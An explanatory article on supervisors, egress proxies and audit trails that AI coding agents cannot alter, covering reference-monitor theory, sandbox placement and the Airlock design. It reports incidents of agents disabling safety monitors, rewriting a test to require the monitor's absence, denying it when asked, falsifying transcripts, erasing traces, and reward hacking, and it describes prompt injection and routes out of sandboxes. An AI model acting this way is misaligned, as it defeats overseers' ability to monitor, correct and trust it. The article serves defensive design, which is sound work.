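# Audit trails and network proxies that an AI agent cannot alter

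## What the supervisor, the proxy and the audit trail each do

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It chooses a tool call, such as running a command or fetching a web page, sees the result, and chooses again until it has finished the task. Programmers use agents to write, repair and test software, which usually requires running code and reaching the internet. An agent that can do both can also send a private key to a stranger, even by mistake. Operators therefore often place a separate program, the supervisor, between the agent and the network. The supervisor opens outside connections for the agent, refuses those that its rules do not permit, and logs every attempt. This combines two old computer security practices, filtering outgoing traffic and keeping logs that the programs or people being logged cannot change.

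### The parts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's loop as work on a growing list of messages. The list begins with standing instructions and the user's request. The model reads the whole list and produces output. If the output contains a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool and appends the result to the list, and the model reads the list again. The loop ends when the model signals that it is done or when the loop reaches its step limit.

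The surrounding program, called the harness, is ordinary code. It usually keeps the transcript, the record of messages, reasoning and tool calls. The transcript is often stored in plain files that the agent's own tools can write to.

The agent's code runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that may be a process with few permissions, a container or a virtual machine. Docker's sandbox product for agents sets typical limits. The agent can reach only two sets of files on the host (the machine running the sandbox), its working folder and a shared store of skills. It cannot use the host's network directly, and its ordinary connections go through a proxy on the host to allowed destinations.

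A proxy is a program that makes connections for another program. The egress (outbound) proxy is the part of the supervisor that all outgoing network traffic must pass through. simedw points out in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* that a firewall rule that allows connections to a model provider's address allows every operation at that address. But a proxy that can read requests can distinguish between operations, so it can let an agent read from a code repository and block it from writing to it.

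The supervisor enforces an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or requests, and refuses everything else. In OpenShell, a sandbox runtime for agents, an entry must match the destination host, the port and the program making the call, according to NVIDIA's *best practices*. Docker's *Policies* page warns that an entry for a broad domain such as github.com lets the agent reach anything on it, including whatever other users have put there.

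The audit trail is the supervisor's own record of attempts, decisions and outcomes. When the supervisor refuses a request, it records the blocked attempt and the reason there.

### One run in two records

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to update one package in a Python project. The allowlist contains the two hosts that such an update normally needs: pypi.org, the public index of Python packages, and files.pythonhosted.org, which serves the files. The agent runs the installer, and the new version arrives. It then runs the project's setup script, which tries to download an extra component from downloads.example.net, a host that is not on the list. The proxy refuses. The script carries on without the component, the tests pass, and the agent reports success. (The example is invented, and so are the times below.)

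| Time | Transcript, kept by the harness | Audit trail, written by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Tool call: install the newest version of the package | |
| 14:02:11 | | ALLOWED pip to pypi.org:443 |
| 14:02:12 | | ALLOWED pip to files.pythonhosted.org:443 |
| 14:02:15 | Tool result: new version in place | |
| 14:02:40 | Tool call: run the setup script | |
| 14:02:41 | | DENIED curl to downloads.example.net:443, no matching rule |
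| 14:02:42 | Tool result: "optional component unavailable, continuing" | |
| 14:02:58 | Message to the developer: package updated, tests pass | |

Both records are accurate, but the transcript does not show that anything tried to reach downloads.example.net. It contains only the command that the harness passes on and the text that comes back, and a script can open a connection without printing anything about it. The audit trail shows the connection but not the task, the setup script or the agent's reasons for running it.

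Real supervisors write much the same log entries. Collabnix's *network policy*, a workshop on Docker's sandboxes, shows a Python installation logged as two allowed connections, first to pypi.org and then to files.pythonhosted.org. NVIDIA shows an OpenShell log entry for a refused connection, which lists the calling program, its process number, the destination and the reason "no matching policy".

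The response an agent gets when its request is refused is less uniform. GitHub's *Security Architecture* documents a firewall for agents that run in automated software builds. The agent's command receives HTTP code 403 ("forbidden"), and the proxy logs the time and source of the attempt. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, an overview of the same tool, describes a test in which the command for an unlisted site times out. A timeout looks like a network fault from inside the sandbox, so the agent may reasonably try again or look for another copy of the file, which is a good reason to make refusals explicit. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that can hold an agent's actions before releasing them, requires the monitor to tell the agent about a refusal so that the agent does not continue as if the action had taken place.

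Blocked requests may be harmless. GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* shows a log summary with three blocked requests to the JavaScript package registry and two to the Python one, and recommends adding those registries to the allowlist.

### The reference monitor

Engineers judge such a checkpoint by a standard that is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents the findings of a panel that the Air Force had asked to plan the necessary research. The panel worried most about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write a program to take control of the operating system. Commercial systems offered little defence because their designers had assumed that violations would be accidental.

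Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorised references. He pictured the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. An allowlist is a small part of that matrix. The agent has one row, or several if the rules differ by calling program, and the columns are internet hosts.

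He set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because a check gives no protection if the program being checked can alter it. It must always be invoked, because any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements.

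Anderson applied the test to a machine then in use, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system to read or write data. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not pass the test as the mechanism either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and teams of testers had already broken into it.

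Current agents fail in a similar way. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that their access checks are inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refuses can still go through the shell. The paper also argues that rules written into the prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. That seems right, because a model may ignore such a rule, text it reads later may override it, and nobody can test a model's obedience on every possible input.

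The second requirement is the hard one for an egress proxy. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) says that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. "The agent" here includes the model, the code that drives it and every process they start, so the download command inside the setup script counts as the agent even though the model never typed it. Controlling the network also leaves other channels open. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes two ways of forcing a tool's network traffic through a gate, and says that neither covers a write to a shared folder that another process then acts on, or a message to another program on the same machine. An egress proxy can be a reference monitor for the network, but a designer has to deal with those other routes separately.

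### The trusted computing base

Every security claim depends on a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. "Trusted" here means that the claim relies on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* states that "A trusted system must be trusted for something", so one has to write down the claim before listing the base.

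The claim that the sandbox reached no host outside the allowlist and that the audit trail contains every attempt depends on the processor, the host's operating system, the software that enforces the sandbox, the network rules that lead to the proxy, the proxy itself, the allowlist and the log storage. Anyone with administrator rights over those parts can make the claim false. GitHub's page states its assumption as "trusted host, untrusted agent" and acknowledges that an attacker with full control of the host could delete the network rules and let traffic escape.

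The model, the harness, the package and the setup script are not on that list, so the claim still holds however they malfunction. This is the main benefit of the arrangement, because these parts change most often and people understand them least.

Size matters for the reason Anderson gave. Pirch and colleagues recommend keeping the trusted core small, but caution that moving functions out of it helps only if the moved parts also lose privileges. Adding features to the proxy makes this harder. For example, GitHub's firewall has an optional mode that decrypts web traffic to filter on full addresses, and GitHub lists a slightly larger attack surface among the mode's drawbacks. Few real deployments can fully meet the third requirement, since the supervisor usually runs on a general-purpose operating system much larger than the one Anderson rejected, but a builder can still keep the supervisor's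 own code short enough to read.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the untrusted part may try and what the defender assumes it cannot do. Here, any process in the sandbox may make any request at any time, for any reason. The agent may make a mistake, such as misreading a host name. An outsider may steer it by planting instructions in a web page, README file or comment that it reads, which is called prompt injection. Or the agent may pursue its task in ways that nobody authorised. In the package example, it might decide that the missing component matters and look for a copy on an unapproved site.

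The design does not need to decide between these. The proxy receives the same request in each case and refuses it because the host is not on the list. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) formalises this by proving that a monitored system keeps to its rules whatever actions the agent proposes. The proof assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, but it does assume that every action passes through the monitor and that the monitor identifies each action correctly. Users therefore have to trust the monitoring infrastructure instead of the model.

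Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted, and they offer some evidence for doing so. They repeated their attacks on IronClaw, an agent built with security as a main goal, using Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, and both models carried out most of the attacks without objection. Newer models may resist more often, but the attacks targeted weaknesses in the agent's construction, which a more careful model would not remove.

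The threat model does not cover dishonest host administrators, outsiders who have taken over the host, or hardware failures. Anderson's concept had similar limits, since it assumed that the system could identify its users and that someone had physically secured the machine.

### Preventing, recording and understanding

The allowlist blocks only requests that its rules don't permit. As simedw writes, "Bad rules still leak data." For example, if the rules let an agent write to a code-hosting site, the agent can publish a secret there and the proxy will pass the request.

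The system has to record the actions it allows as well as those it blocks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, in which the system observes and evaluates an action, from enforcement, in which it blocks or changes the action. It argues that the mediator must be present everywhere, even if it enforces nowhere, because the audit record depends on the full sequence of events. If the registry announces next month that the new release contained malicious code, the two ALLOWED lines in the example will help establish which sandboxes contacted the registry and when. A log of refusals alone would not include those connections.

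Understanding a request is harder, because the audit trail records the supervisor's reason for refusing it, in the DENIED line, but not the agent's reason for making it. *Kairos* treats this as a limit of monitors in general. Whether an action is legitimate often depends on where the instruction came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on the user's intent, which nobody can write down fully in advance. A monitor that can answer only yes or no will therefore refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. To find out why the setup script requested its extra component, a person has to read the script and the transcript, and the agent may have been able to write to both.

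## Why the agent should not keep the record it is judged by

A developer who reads only the transcript of the package update will conclude that the run was uneventful. A transcript with no record of harm is good evidence that none occurred if a harmful run would have left an entry, but it is very weak evidence if whatever caused the harm could also have deleted that entry.

An agent that can edit its log may commit a violation, then remove the one entry that records it and leave the rest in place. The log then looks as complete as the log of an innocent run, so reading it more carefully won't help. Most other causes of missing entries are less serious. A full disk or a crash, for example, destroys ordinary entries along with important ones, so a reader can see the gap. To prevent the agent from removing entries selectively, a program that it cannot influence has to write them and keep them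 where the agent cannot reach them.

### What a clean log is worth

Suppose an operator has 20,000 runs, and 1% of them contain a violation, such as sending a file to an unauthorised host. The logging software records 95% of violations and never writes a false entry. The table uses these invented figures to compare a log the agent cannot alter with one from which a violating agent erases the entry nine times in ten.

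| | Log out of the agent's reach | Log that the agent can edit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 200 | 200 |
| Violations that the software logs | 190 | 190 |
| Entries that the agent then erases | 0 | 171 |
| Violations with a clean log | 10 | 181 |
| All runs with a clean log | 19,810 | 19,981 |
| Probability of a violation, given a clean log | about 0.05% | about 0.9% |

Before opening the log, the operator puts the probability of a violation at 1%. A clean log lowers that to about 0.05% if it comes from the protected system, but only to about 0.9% if it comes from the editable one, so the operator learns almost nothing from the editable log.

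The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. Let p be the probability of a violation before anyone reads the log, c the share of violations that the software captures, and e the share of captured entries that a violating agent erases. Then

P(violation | clean log) = p(1 − c(1 − e)) / [p(1 − c(1 − e)) + (1 − p)]

The term 1 − c(1 − e) is the chance that a violation leaves a clean log. Raising c hardly changes the result when e is high. With c at 100% and e still at 90%, the answer remains about 0.9%. To bring it below 0.1% with the original capture rate, the operator would have to know that violating agents erase the entry less than about 5% of the time. The operator cannot learn that rate from the editable log, because a successful erasure leaves nothing to count. They would have to compare the log with a separate record, which they could use to judge the agent instead.

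The example also understates the problem with an editable log, because it assumes no entries are false. A program that can delete lines from a file can usually add them too, so even an entry that reports a violation might be wrong.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that one authenticated record of an action, together with a complete list of what the agent was permitted to do, can be enough to contradict a claim that the agent kept to its rules. Supporting the claim is harder because it requires independent records that would show any violation. Signing the log doesn't remove this requirement, because if the audited party leaves out a forbidden action, its signatures on the remaining entries are still valid. A hash chain, which links the entries so that later edits can be detected, also remains valid if the action was never logged.

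The paper cites an experiment from another preprint that tested this with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result is expected because a hash chain protects only the entries that reach it, true or false.

### Corruption without malice

An agent's log can become unreliable even if the agent intends no deception, because an outsider may manipulate the agent. Text planted in a web page may tell it to send a file somewhere and then remove the transfer from the log, and an agent that follows the first instruction will probably follow the second. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends tamper-resistant logs because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. It also reports that the cybersecurity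 centre of NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

The outsider's instructions can also arrive as software. Pirch and colleagues studied agents that users extend with skills, which are packages of instructions and tools, often from third parties. They cite a February 2026 finding by the scanning service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious skills.

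Training can have a similar effect with no outsider involved. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends on a log that the agent can edit, the agent can break a rule, delete the entry, and score as well as if it had followed the rule. Training can then reinforce this behaviour even if nobody intends it to.

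OpenAI describes how agents learn such shortcuts in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems during tests. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent gained access to the original anyway, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's later review found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident.

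Ordinary errors also corrupt records. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one that affects long sessions with coding agents. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, the software condenses it into a summary, which the model then treats as fact. Vaughan, who credits a July 2026 paper by Tamba, gives the example of a script that the system kills after it has printed partial results but before it has saved anything. The summary still lists the printed lines as confirmed results.

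The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports a simpler case from a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead a group of agents. One researcher insisted that an agent delete an email, although the agent had no tool for doing so. The agent eventually reset its own email program and reported the problem solved, but it had only cut off its own access to the email, which was still on the provider's server. The researchers found such gaps between an agent's report and the actual state of the system in several of their case studies.

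Sometimes nobody can tell which cause was responsible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two such cases from ordinary engineering work inside OpenAI. In one, a researcher told an agent not to post anything in Slack, the company's chat app, while it searched there for employee feedback. When a safety monitor in the software stalled, the agent first decided that the rule did not cover automatic safety alerts. It then decided that the rule did cover them, and a subagent (another agent handling part of the work for it) emptied the lists of people who received the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no human heard of them. The agent told the researcher only that no messages had gone out.

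The first case happened on 3 October and the second three days later, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. In the second case, an agent was copying software from one project to another, with an instruction never to disable the monitor. According to Help Net Security, the agent loosened that instruction when it delegated the job, and both agents then took the looser wording as permission to drop the monitor. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

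The replaced test illustrates the problem most clearly, because the agent removed the monitor and, in the same piece of work, the check that would have revealed the removal. When asked, the agent gave a false answer. OpenAI said it did not yet know whether the models had failed to understand why monitoring matters or tended to evade it.

The security firm Asymmetric Security met the same difficulty when it investigated other OpenAI agents that had gained unauthorised access to government websites. It found that the agents had then tried to erase traces of their activity, but it could not determine whether the cover-up was deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. Intent matters for training the next model, but it makes little difference to the design of a log, because the entry is missing whether the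 agent removed it on purpose or by mistake.

### How well current agents protect their logs

Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI store their transcripts in files that the agents' own tools can modify, which protects the record poorly. In an ordinary operating system, the audit trail is written by the kernel, the core program that user programs cannot modify.

The team ran each program in a fresh container and judged the results by the container's state afterwards, not by what the tools reported. In bypass mode, the most permissive of the three tested, Claude Code and Codex CLI rewrote their own transcripts. Gemini CLI refused only because a filter on one kind of shell command happened to catch the attempt, which the paper does not count as protection.

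A forged transcript can mislead the agent as well as an auditor, because the program loads the transcript back into the model's input when a user resumes a saved session. Each of the three programs loaded a forged record as a user message in all eight of its runs. They ignored records in the wrong format but did not check where a record came from. Anyone who can edit a saved session can therefore give the agent instructions in the user's name. Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in a component of Codex CLI that uses a model to review the agent's actions and stores its verdicts in a file the agent can write to.

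These results cover only particular versions of three programs, all connected to the same model, and the rewriting took place in bypass mode. They show what the software permits but not how often an agent would do it, so they can't be used to estimate e. The nine-in-ten erasure rate in the example above is an assumption.

Pirch and colleagues found much the same in general-purpose assistants, which manage a user's email, calendar and files. Most of these agents keep a simple log in JSON, a common text format, and a malicious skill or tool can overwrite it. The paper recommends that only the runtime (its term for the harness) should be able to write to the log, and that the storage should be append-only, so that it accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. This is sensible, but it works only if the harness runs with privileges that the agent's tools lack. In all four agents that Pirch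 and colleagues tested, the code that controls access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes untrusted input.

Public documentation rarely covers independent checks. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn that the system that acted may also write the explanation and validation of its actions. They examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's actions, but only 4 made clear whether the party checking the work was independent of the agent. These counts do not measure how common independent checks are, because companies may have controls they do not publish, and Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail. The counts do suggest that a buyer who wants to know who writes the log will usually have to ask.

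### Attempts to alter logs

Agents have also tried to change their records when no researcher had set them up to do it. OpenAI reports that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide from an automated grader that they had cheated to get an answer. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

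METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a less reassuring account of the same incident. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to investigate. They had about 1,300 transcripts. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts, a recorded tool call or its result did not match what had actually run. The investigators noticed only small test alterations, but they could not rule out larger ones, which would have been harder to detect. They used AI models to search the material because there was too much of it to read.

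The two accounts are difficult to reconcile completely, since the altered passages were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Part of the explanation may be that erasing an old entry is different from falsifying a new one. METR saw no sign that any agent had managed to remove earlier entries from its transcript in the period under review, and the preparations for the false entries remained visible there. But the agents had some success in controlling what went into the record next. Moving a log out of the agent's reach prevents only erasure. Catching a false entry requires a second record whose contents do not come from the agent's side at all.

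The 7% figure comes from transcripts of agents that had joined an unauthorised message board during a test of hacking skills, many of them with impossible tasks, so it does not apply to agents in general. The agents' stated motive was always to fool the automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI had not set up any such check.

Some agents found that they could edit or delete the log files inside their own containers. They concluded, correctly in METR's view, that these files were not the authoritative copy, but a few deleted them anyway in case it helped. The deletions did not harm the investigation, because METR read transcripts stored elsewhere.

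### The reasons that only the transcript contains

One objection to relying on a supervisor's log is that it does not contain the agent's reasons. An operator who discards the transcript as unreliable will know what happened at the network boundary but not why.

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used public wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The investigators had only what the agents had posted. From this outside record, they could build a timeline and infer that the agents had pooled answers to a web research task. They could also restore most of the deleted pages, because the wiki's software had kept an edit history. But they could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing, and they expected that the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts,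 would provide much more evidence about motives.

That reasoning can be very informative, even when the agent is trying to deceive. OpenAI reports that its models described their attempts to deceive the grader very explicitly in their chain of thought. METR found that agents which worked hard to falsify their recorded actions showed no interest in altering their recorded reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. The investigators were not sure why, but they suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought. If so, agents trained differently could start to falsify their reasoning too. An operator should use this evidence while it is available but should not base a security claim on it.

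It makes sense to log an agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its network traffic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log tool calls, their outcomes, and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, and asks the organisations that deploy agents to protect those logs. Li and colleagues call for an append-only log of tool calls outside the agent's control. They also want every action to be traceable to the input that prompted it, so that an investigator could find the document that caused an agent to misbehave. A network log alone does not show which input prompted an action.

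The harness can send a copy of each message to the supervisor's storage as soon as it appears. The agent can then no longer revise old entries, but the entries may still be false. Each one should therefore be labeled with its author: the user, the model, a tool, the harness or the supervisor. If the model writes that it downloaded a file, the entry is a claim by the model, while the proxy's record of the connection is an observation by a program that the agent does not control.

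The label naming an entry's source has to come from the storage system, which can identify the program that supplied the entry, and not from the entry's text. Li and colleagues tested what happens when a subagent's report to its parent agent contains a false sender label. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report so that the label could not pass as real. Codex CLI inserted the report unchanged under a plain-text label, so the false label was indistinguishable from a genuine one.

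A reviewer with labelled copies of both records can match entries by time and look for disagreements. Most disagreements will have innocent explanations, but each is a specific thing to check.

| Audit trail | Transcript | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A connection | No matching tool call | A script or background program made the connection, or the tool call is missing from the transcript |
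| No connection | A successful download | The file came from a local copy, the download never took place, or the traffic went around the proxy |
| A refusal | A report of success | The task did not need the file, the agent found it elsewhere, or the report is false |
| A connection to one host | A request to a different host | The site redirected the request, or the transcript is wrong |

In the package update, the refusal at 14:02:41 has no matching tool call, but the agent had started the setup script one second earlier. The reviewer can open the script, preferably a copy from before the run, and find the line that requests the component. If someone had deleted the script call from the transcript, the refusal would still be in the audit trail, unexplained, and the reviewer would know where to start looking.

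When the transcript and the audit trail disagree about whether a connection took place, the reviewer should believe the audit trail, provided that the sandbox has no other route to the network. To learn the agent's reasons, the reviewer has to read the transcript as an investigator reads a statement from someone involved in the events, checking it against the audit trail wherever the two overlap.

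## Where to place the supervisor

Whether the agent can change the audit trail depends on where the supervisor runs. The same is true of the policy, the set of rules that includes the allowlist. The table compares six placements, from the least separated to the most, by asking what would have to fail before the agent could change either one. (A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.)

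| Where the supervisor runs | What would have to fail | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| In a library inside the agent's process | Nothing | Almost nothing |
| In another process under the same user account | Nothing, unless the kernel also restricts the agent | One more program to run |
| Under a separate account, with kernel limits on the agent | The kernel or the file permissions | Administrator setup that differs between operating systems |
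| In a separate container | The kernel that both containers share, or the container settings | More setup, with little loss of speed |
| On the host, with the agent in a virtual machine | The hypervisor, the proxy, or a path that the host shares with the virtual machine | Memory, disk space and startup time, and less visibility for security tools |
| In a second, hardware-isolated virtual machine | The supervisor's own software, the firmware or the processor | Special hardware, and slower transfers in the one prototype described below |

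Many agents use the setups near the top of the table. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of agent projects, found that 17% used no isolation, 45% ran tools in child processes with basic resource limits, and 31% used containers. It also found that 40% kept no log of security events.

### Under the agent's own account

The simplest supervisor is a library that a developer imports into the agent's program. It can check the name and arguments of each tool call before the tool runs, and it needs no new infrastructure. *AgentKernel* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit works this way and points out that any code in the same process can in principle bypass such checks. The library also cannot monitor what child processes do. Like the harness in the package update, it can detect that the setup script starts but not that the script opens a connection.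 It cannot block that connection either, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains.

Moving the supervisor into its own process keeps the log running if the agent crashes. It offers little protection against a hostile agent, because operating systems grant most permissions to user accounts rather than to individual programs. A process can normally edit any file its account owns and stop any other process running under that account. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could all rewrite their own settings in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI could also do so in a less permissive mode for file edits.

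Signing log entries does not prevent forgery if the signing key belongs to an account that other programs also use. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox that signs a record of everything crossing its boundary. If the signing program runs under the account that operates the sandbox, any other program running under that account on the developer's computer could forge a record, though the agent could not, because it runs in a virtual machine. The verification tool therefore gives these records its lowest assurance grade. If the signing program has its own account, a forger would need control of that account or of the whole host.

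### A separate account with kernel limits

If the supervisor runs under its own account, the agent has no permission to edit the supervisor's files or stop its process. The kernel can also restrict what the agent's processes do, and every program they start inherits the limits. *Stop Means Stop* demonstrates a kernel filter that lets tool processes connect only to the gate.

Zed's *Sandboxing* describes how the code editor uses the kernel to limit an agent's commands, through Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. The commands can write inside the project folder, except to the files where Git keeps its settings and history. They have no network access until the user approves it, but they can read most of the disk.

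Zed warns that operating systems have had bugs in such features before, and that programs outside the sandbox can undo its protection. For example, an agent may put a malicious command in a Makefile (a file of build instructions). When the developer next builds the project in an ordinary terminal, the command runs outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions, so it can alter a log kept under the developer's account. A log kept under a separate account is still safe unless the developer runs the build as an administrator.

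This placement slows the agent only a little and may save time. After Anthropic added a similar sandbox to Claude Code, users saw 84% fewer permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. But in that design, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command, and Anthropic notes that an injected prompt or a tired user can get that program to run a command without them. Sandbox setup can also fail without stopping the work. If Bubblewrap is missing, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and show a warning in the tool output. An operator whose log depends on the sandbox should make the run stop if setup fails.

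### A separate container

A container has its own view of files, processes and the network. OpenShell, for example, can run the agent in one container and its supervisor in another. An agent that becomes administrator inside its container still cannot open the supervisor's files, because they are not visible from that container. But both containers share the host's kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw may reach the supervisor.

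Anthropic protects the shared kernel on claude.ai with gVisor, a program that itself handles most of the requests a container makes to the kernel. The container's settings matter as much as the kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that mounting the host's Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, would give the agent full access to the user's environment. Developers sometimes mount the socket so that an agent can build containers.

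### A proxy on the host, outside the virtual machine

Docker's product for agents avoids the shared kernel by giving each agent a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent has administrator rights inside and can install whatever it likes. Docker relies on the hypervisor for isolation, not on permissions within the virtual machine. The proxy on the host filters the agent's connections and adds API keys to the agent's requests, so the keys never enter the virtual machine. The University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* explains that the user also reads the log on the host, with a command that shows what the proxy blocked and why.

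An agent with full control of its virtual machine must therefore break the hypervisor or the proxy, or use a path that the host shares with it. The main shared path is the project folder, where the agent by default edits the developer's own files directly. These files include Git hooks, which are scripts that run when the developer commits or pushes code. A planted hook would run on the host with the developer's permissions, which on a single developer's machine normally include changing the network policy. Tools that the developer registers as local servers also run on the host, outside the sandbox.

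Docker provides ways to close these paths. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy of the repository, and its changes reach the host only when the developer fetches them. An organisation can also set the policy centrally, so it no longer depends on one computer's settings. Ghosh goes further by giving the virtual machine no network card. The agent's changes come back as a patch, and the host checks each file in it before writing anything. The host requires explicit consent for files that could affect later automated builds.

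The delay is small. The monitor in *Kairos*, which also runs on the host outside a microVM, adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to a network request. Memory and disk use are a bigger drawback, since each sandbox needs a virtual machine and its own copy of Docker's background service, according to Docker's *Architecture*.

Anthropic found two less obvious problems with running Claude Cowork, its assistant for general office work, in a virtual machine. Any startup failure in the virtual machine made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop out and left only code execution inside. Corporate customers also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this does not replace live monitoring.

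Hypervisors can fail too. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the conclusion of a test that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills, because the virtual machine exposes too much code to attack. An agent that escapes this way reaches the host, where the proxy and the log are.

### Airlock: two hardware-isolated virtual machines

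*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), from Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes a design in which taking over the host is not enough to defeat the supervisor. The design uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory is protected by the processor and its firmware from everything else on the computer, including the host's operating system and hypervisor.

Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. Putting them in one would protect both from the host, but an agent that took over that machine's kernel would also control the supervisor. The workload machine contains the agent, its tools and its subagents. The Airlock machine contains OpenShell's supervisor, the policies, the real credentials and the service that writes the log.

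The workload machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. It has two paths to the outside, one for connections and one for files, and the Airlock machine serves both. The supervisor handles connections as it does elsewhere in OpenShell. The Airlock machine checks every file request from the workload machine against a separate file policy, even if the requesting program has administrator rights.

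The host normally provides a virtual machine's devices, so it could read or change these requests. Airlock gives the two machines a region of memory that only they can access, and changes the firmware so that they can notify each other without involving the host. The firmware connects them only if their policies agree, and neither machine can change its policy afterwards. The firmware also signs a report, called an attestation, that lets an outside party check which software each machine started with and how the two are connected.

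Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may be hostile from the start, may escape its container and take over the workload machine's kernel, and may have help from a hostile host. They trust the processor, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, including a complete Linux kernel. They also trust the user to choose the right policy. If these assumptions hold, the agent cannot change the policy or the log, whatever it does in its own machine. They also keep earlier log entries in a ledger outside the device in case the Airlock machine is compromised.

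The guarantees exclude physical attacks, flaws in the hardware or firmware, denial of service, and misuse of remote services that the policy permits. The host still schedules both machines, so it can delay or stop them. A workload that cooperates with the host could also pass information to it through the timing of the workload's actions. The design makes this harder but does not prevent it. Files on disk need separate protection against someone replacing them with older versions. Attestation identifies the software that started but does not detect whether anyone has compromised it since.

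No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale when the team built its prototype, so they tested the prototype's functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the missing features in software. An agent worked through 12 tasks, six times each, first with all of OpenShell in one confidential virtual machine and then with Airlock. The times below are means per task, without the ledger.

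| Part of the task | One machine | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s | −1% |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s | +28% |
| Local work | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |

Local work slowed by a third, but it makes up less than a quarter of the total. Socket throughput, measured separately, fell by 51–70%, whereas putting the two programs in separate containers kept it within 13% of the baseline. The slowest rate with Airlock was still 4.1 gigabits per second, faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network port, which probably helps explain why the drop did so little harm. Writes that must reach the disk before the program continues were affected more, taking 2.5 times as long.

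The prototype cannot show that the isolation works because its board lacks the hardware checks that would enforce it. The paper argues that the design is secure but reports no attempt to break it. The speeds are also approximate. The team expects real hardware to be faster, but nobody has measured it.

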